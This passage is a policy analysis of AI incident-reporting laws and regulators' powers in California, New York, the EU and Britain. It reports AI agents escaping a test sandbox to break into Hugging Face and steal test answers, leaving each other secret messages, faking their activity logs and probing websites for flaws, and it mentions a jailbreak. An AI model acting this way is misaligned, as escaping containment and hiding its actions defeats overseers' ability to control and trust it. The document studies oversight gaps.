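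These definitions are narrow. LawAI points out that they exclude cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told a California Assembly hearing in August that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model against 30 organizations, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. A similar operation that caused a billion dollars of damage would probably fall outside the definitions because people directed it.

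The Amazon jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 would not have been reportable either, since it hurt nobody and the model deceived nobody. The same is true of a laboratory test showing that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states that it aims to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems. But three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only after someone has been harmed, when policymakers would probably have heard about it anyway.

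### What happens to a report

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires only a short report, covering the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). The law has no step for follow-up questions like the one in BIS's proposed reporting rule. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would need to know about an escape like the one at OpenAI, such as how strong the test environment was, what the models had been told to do and how long the company took to notice. A developer could leave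 out all of this and still comply with SB 53.

The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, runs the portal for these reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It makes sense for the center to review reports of hacking incidents first, but it has no obvious expertise in biological weapons and, unlike CAISI, does not test models.

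Cal OES or the attorney general may, but need not, share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and legislators who receive them may get redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025).

Cal OES cannot order a developer to do anything about an incident. LawAI found that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law. Under the reporting section, the office can make rules only to recognize equivalent federal standards. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Jonathan Snow, who heads the office's homeland security division, told the Assembly hearing that the centre was still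 writing its procedures for responding to reports.

### Fines, and who can receive them

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists three grounds: failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about compliance, and failing to report an incident. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. Private citizens cannot sue over these violations.

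Smaller frontier developers must file the same incident reports but do not face this fine. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that, to win over opponents, lawmakers also dropped mandatory audits and a provision letting the attorney general update definitions by regulation.

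Developers can be fined for failing to report or for breaking their own commitments, but having a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. A developer that reported on time, described its risks truthfully and followed a weak framework would owe no fine.

Employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a company has hidden an incident. SB 53 and older state law protect any employee who reports a violation to the authorities. Staff who work on critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic risk, even when no one has broken the law. But the protection does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, who do much of the testing. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though the worker can also sue.

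### Has anyone filed a report?

Nobody has published the number of reports the portal has received. At the Assembly hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether it had received any. He answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold", but he gave no number (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). Mission Local reported that Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

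The first official count of incidents could come in the annual summary that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the governor starting 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, listed no filing as of August. The summary will contain only anonymized totals for incidents that the office has reviewed, and it may be very short because the law covers so few developers.

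Snow's view of the Hugging Face break-in is open to argument. The first three categories do not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the remaining question is whether the break-in falls under deception. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

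In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The element that is harder to show is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but a lawyer for OpenAI could fairly argue that stealing test answers falls far short of causing $1 billion of damage.

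Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings. Cal OES has given no public sign of reconsidering since then. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but the state learned about the first known break-in of its kind from a company's blog post.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and it did not require deception. But the bill also required the incident to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

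California's attorney general does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on its Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 400 times higher, but the Unfair Competition Law has no 50-victim threshold.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so New York's shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

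| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognize federal standards | General power to carry out the act |

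The rule-making power may matter more than the deadline. Arnold and Llerena argue that nobody can predict which incidents will be most informative, so an agency must be able to adjust the requirements. New York's office might, for example, require more detail in a report, but it could not rewrite the statute's definition of an incident. The Department of Financial Services has also long supervised banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity, whereas Cal OES is mainly an emergency agency.

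### Models that never leave the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for this, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI had never released.

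Most government powers depend on something leaving the company.

| Power | What it depends on | Reach over an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | The developer's consent | CAISI can examine the model but not restrict it |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's participation | A developer that plans no release has little reason to take part |
| Export controls | An export, or a release of technology to a foreign person | Foreign employees who work with the weights, but not American staff |
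| Procurement | A federal purchase | Very little if the government is not buying the model |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Deception, or injury to consumers | False claims about internal safety, or harm that spreads outside |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports and risk summaries, but no orders |

SB 53 covers more than the others because its duties begin when training starts. Its most distinctive requirement is that every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Such use could include having a model write the company's code, run its experiments or help to train its successor.

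An early version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries. The state must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor or the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. If a company's summary said that a model was evading its controls, Cal OES would have no express authority to forward it to CAISI or the NSA, the agencies best able to judge it. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since internal models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

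The timetable is also loose. If a developer files its summary on 1 October and concludes four days later that an internal model can escape any of its test environments, the next summary is not due until January. The developer may also propose a different "reasonable" schedule. The 15-day rule does not apply either if nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone.

The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments, without setting minimum standards for them, gives companies a reason to assess less. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and fining them if they don't follow it, but each company writes its own framework.

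In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had crossed a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to summarize assessments like this for Cal OES, but whether OpenAI did so is confidential. The law requires a public transparency report only before a developer deploys a model, so a company can avoid publishing one for its most dangerous system by keeping that system in-house.

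California has additional leverage over OpenAI through a 2025 agreement that covers no other developer. The agreement, in which Attorney General Rob Bonta accepted the company's restructuring, included binding security commitments, among them an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article.

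### Plans for stronger powers

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed having developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face incident. But monitoring only helps the state if someone has to report the findings, and an amendment based on that incident could miss other kinds.

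On 18 November, Newsom's administration proposed going much further. A report by the state's Government Operations Agency, written with advice from four outside experts, recommends state safety standards as a baseline, ongoing independent oversight and wider incident reporting. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which models design their own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). A shutdown power that covered internal models would fill the largest gap in the table above.

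These are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and Legislature will decide what to do with them. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start generally requires a two-thirds vote or another special procedure (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California has already passed two audit laws, but neither requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

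### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump and many Republicans in Congress want a single national policy in place of state AI laws. Government Technology reported in 2025 that the president's spending bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. Later that year, an effort to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed.

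Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, which was still in force in late November.

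An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override SB 53 by statute, and an agency could override it by regulation if Congress had authorized it to. Otherwise the Justice Department would need to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution. The claim that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce looks weak, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

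A free-speech challenge is more likely to succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework is similar. That argument is weaker for incident reports, which are confidential and mostly factual, so a court could strike down the publication duty and leave the reports to Cal OES in place.

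If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, officials would lose the only compulsory reports they now receive about frontier models. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, thinks the federal government is the better regulator and told Mission Local that he wants a national AI safety institute with regulatory powers. The case for federal regulation is good, since a state cannot easily judge a threat to national security and developers would prefer to fill in one form rather than three.

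Under SB 53, Cal OES can recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force might qualify if the administration published suitable standards for it. A developer that chose to follow federal guidance and then ignored it would be breaking California law, even if the guidance was not binding under federal law.

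## The European Union: the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, fine a developer that hides an incident. The Commission can also make a developer hand over documents, open a model to testing, reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from sale in Europe. California can fine a developer for hiding an incident too, but it cannot take the model off the market. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, uses the EU powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

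### What developers must report

The Act's rules for "general-purpose AI models" apply to any company, or "provider", that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each provider must document its model, inform the businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that line, and a provider can argue that a model above it is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so the first notice may arrive before training ends. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic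 risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The duty is to report to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55 that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Act gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply, does:

| What the model helped to cause | First report due |
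|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, the provider's response and, eventually, the root cause, which is far more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

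The Code also covers more than the Act. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the first, third and fourth rows of the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a break-in that did little damage fell outside the law. Neither text appears to cover a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone, such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

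For dangers that have not yet caused an incident, the AI Office depends on two other documents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Code requires providers to send the AI Office their general safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model's test results and safeguards by the time of launch. A provider acting in good faith can send the model report up to 15 business days late, so the public may have a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the report.

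*Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 providers that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that have not signed must still comply with the Act. The Commission has said it will send them more requests for information and expect more detailed answers (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

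### From a request to a withdrawal

The Commission has four main powers over providers, and the Act attaches procedural rights to each.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the provider is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A request that states its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through a software interface or to the source code | The same, with reasons for demanding access |
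| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Written reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to be heard |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Preliminary findings, a hearing and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can hire independent experts to do the testing. A Scientific Panel of 60 outside specialists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The panel has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

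Before demanding documents, access or changes, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. In talks under Article 93, the provider may offer to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

These steps usually come in order, but the Act doesn't always require it. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but an order to restrict or withdraw a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission could therefore order a withdrawal and hear the company afterwards. To defend that order in court, it would still need evidence that a milder measure would not have worked.

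Even the ordinary procedure gives a company much more than Anthropic got before it switched off Fable 5 in June. It is also slower, because the ten working days alone take two weeks and the Commission would normally have spent time before that collecting documents and testing the model.

An order to withdraw a model would apply only in the European market, so Americans could keep using it. The Commission also has no officers of its own who can force entry to a building, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that it needs national authorities for any physical coercion. Its practical leverage over a company in San Francisco is the threat of a fine and the loss of European customers.

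### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that turned over €20 billion last year could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

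Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the developer in the example had turned over €5 billion the year before, a fine imposed twelve months earlier could not have exceeded €150 million, even if its sales had quadrupled by then.

Article 101, as legislators adopted it in 2024, puts refusing a request, giving misleading answers and denying access under the same 3% limit as the other violations. Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for a provider that refuses to supply information or access, but the adopted article does not include it. The difference matters for safety information because a lower fine for withholding a damaging test result could make it cheaper to withhold the result than to reveal it.

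### What the 2026 amendments changed

The reporting duties began in August 2025, but the Act gave providers a year before the Commission could enforce them. That year ended on schedule, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In May, Christoph had found that the draft did not change Articles 91 to 93. *Regulating AI Agents*, which cites the amended law, describes the same powers, so they appear to be unchanged.

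The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot like ChatGPT, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. This authority is useful because some failures arise from the product rather than the model, but it adds to the workload of the officials who already oversee the models.

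### A duty to respond, or a choice

If a general-purpose model escapes from a test and causes a long blackout, its provider must report the incident to the AI Office, but no article of the AI Act obliges the Commission to act on the report. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 73 will require more if the blackout is caused by the failure of an AI system that controls part of the power grid. The national authority that receives the report must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

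Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act expressly requires an authority to respond to a serious incident only for high-risk systems. For models with systemic risk, it leaves restriction or withdrawal to the Commission's discretion, while the Code calls for the provider to recommend what the regulator should do. The provider usually knows most about the failure, so its recommendation is useful, but it also has the most to lose from a strict response.

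Discretion has some advantages. OpenAI had shut down its research model within days of disclosing the Hugging Face incident, so a compulsory order in the same week might have added only paperwork. Seven days is also very little time to understand a frontier model. But the Commission can decline to act without giving reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined a report and was satisfied or never examined it. A duty to publish a reasoned decision within a fixed period would show that the Commission had made a decision, while leaving it free to choose the remedy.

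### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The recent incidents happened during companies' own tests, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape poorly.

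Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). The Commission also told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

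The Act's text partly supports both views on whether it applies before a model's launch. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that *will* cross the threshold makes little sense if the Act covers nothing before launch. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

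The Hugging Face break-in may be an easier case than the argument makes it seem. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public two days before the intrusion began. The Commission could base a case on Sol and leave unreleased models for later. OpenAI would answer that it was testing a version without the public safeguards, and that Sol played only a small part.

Even if the Commission is right about its jurisdiction, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, does little about an internal model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested measures aimed at the next test, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has fixed its safety problems.

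### Waiting for Mythos

The AI Office's first difficulty was getting access to a model. By May, a month after Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company but had not discussed access in concrete terms. OpenAI had offered access to its new model unprompted, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. The Commission could not compel either company to provide access because Article 92 was not yet enforceable.

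Anthropic later told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, and Brussels raised the matter with Washington, as Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* relays. The June export order then cut off all users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes this access as the result of negotiation, not of a demand under the Act. The AI Office, not ENISA, judges whether Anthropic complies.

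The AI Office could not have opened a formal case over Fable 5 while the model was offline, because Commerce lifted its order a month before the Office's enforcement powers began. If the same thing happened today, the AI Office could demand access under Article 92 and fine a provider that refused. But a US export order could forbid the provider to comply, and the provider would then have to disobey either the US or the EU. An EU official admitted to AFP that the access problem could arise again.

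### Requests after the Hugging Face break-in

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them privately about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The officials are more likely to be right about what the AI Office knew, since a member of parliament would not necessarily hear of a confidential briefing.

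OpenAI also filed a formal report on the break-in. The report was due by about 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline, because OpenAI had linked its agents to the intrusion on 19 or 20 July. The date the report arrived is not public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

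Two other incidents support that worry. Between May and July, OpenAI agents used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt.

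Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI reported neither incident to the AI Office. Infobae interpreted a Commission statement about an OpenAI report as referring to the wiki, but by Euractiv's account it probably referred to Hugging Face. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. The company may have a fair legal argument, since neither incident is known to have caused serious damage. Even so, the regulator was left to learn about misbehaving agents from volunteers.

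The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The larger set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter. The other asked an undisclosed number of developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after launch.

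In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests on the same three safety subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen may have been describing the August requests rather than a new round. By mid-October the Commission had announced no violation or fine, and had given no public sign of using Article 92 to test a model or Article 93 to change one.

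### Too few people, or too little will?

The AI Office has about 125 staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is more than the whole Office has now. Outside experts could fill part of the gap, but few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them work for the companies that build these models.

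The Office can also receive information through its whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports from contractors as well as employees, whereas California's whistleblower protection does not cover contractors. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about its provider. Members of the public cannot use the general complaints tool to report breaches of the model rules, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

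Benifei accepts that the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but says it lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary but insufficient first step. Part of the concern is American retaliation. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

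The Commission replies that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and already working, because they have forced companies to give regulators information. Regnier declined to say what information, which makes the claim impossible to check, though some of the information would no doubt be too sensitive to publish.

A first few months without visible enforcement do not prove much. The Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in August 2023 and opened its first formal case, against X, within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and it did not fine X until December 2025. In Christoph's view, platforms nevertheless began to take the law more seriously once the Commission was visibly investigating. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in the time the X case took, so enforcement at that pace would be much less useful for general-purpose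 models.

The Commission has a quicker option under Article 93, which lets it make commitments offered by a company binding without fining the company or finding it guilty. If OpenAI offered the stricter testing rules it announced after the break-in and the Commission made them binding, OpenAI could no longer drop them when they slowed down a launch.

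## Britain, South Korea and China: three ways of linking information to power

The European AI Office has wide powers, but it spent months without access to a leading model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has tested frontier models since 2023, often before release, but cannot make a developer change any of them. South Korea and China both let a government body order a developer to correct a fault. But South Korea's fine for ignoring such an order is at most about $20,000, and China's tests before launch mostly concern what a chatbot might say.

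### What Britain's institute learns

AISI measures what a model can do, attacks its safeguards, and tests how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The institute gives its findings to the developer and can share them within government. It also publishes some of them, but said in its 2024 account of its methods that it would withhold commercial secrets and details that bear on national security.

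The AI Security Institute's most prominent test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued progress on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer) and a larger improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos was the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether Mythos could seriously damage well-defended systems.

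The test led AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to publish a joint post on how defenders should prepare. The Decoder reports that AISI stressed regular patching, strong access controls, secure configurations and thorough logging. A newer version of Mythos then became the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster estimate.

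Anthropic had decided to limit access to Mythos before AISI published its results, so none of this caused the restriction. If the company had chosen a public launch instead, AISI could only have argued against it.

AISI's access to American models also depends on the US government. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI resumed testing these models in October, after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says, more diplomatically, that the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government.

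In July the institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned action 19 times across ten test runs. Schwab and colleagues group this with similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### British regulators and the missing AI bill

British regulators have mostly dealt with the organizations that a model like Mythos could attack. In 2026 they issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience for financial firms. Schwab and colleagues class it as guidance with some force, because a bank that ignores it can expect its supervisor to raise the matter at their next meeting. The statement places no duty on the companies that build the models. The government has also run two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems. No British regulator appears to have used a legal power against Anthropic over Mythos.

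Before winning the 2024 election, Labour pledged in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that the law would require them to share test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The government has not introduced the bill, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, left it out again, as Jones (2026) points out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) describes the government's preference for putting AI provisions into reforms of particular sectors.

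Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but in September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on a government bill. The government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch".

The only frontier AI bill before Parliament that autumn came from a backbencher, Alex Sobel. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage British security by getting around or displacing human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict the resources that could be used to build such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it lacked government support, and backbench bills rarely become law without it.

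The government's own plan, announced on 12 October, is to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so a reporting duty might fall on the operators of those services and not on AI developers. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but current law does not require them to comply.

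In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models used only inside a company, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

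A power to compel might make developers less willing to cooperate with the institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so a British order could usually do no more than stop them supplying Britain. Even so, the committee has the better argument, because the institute has already lost access once for reasons unrelated to any British power to compel.

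### South Korea: a power to correct and a very small fine

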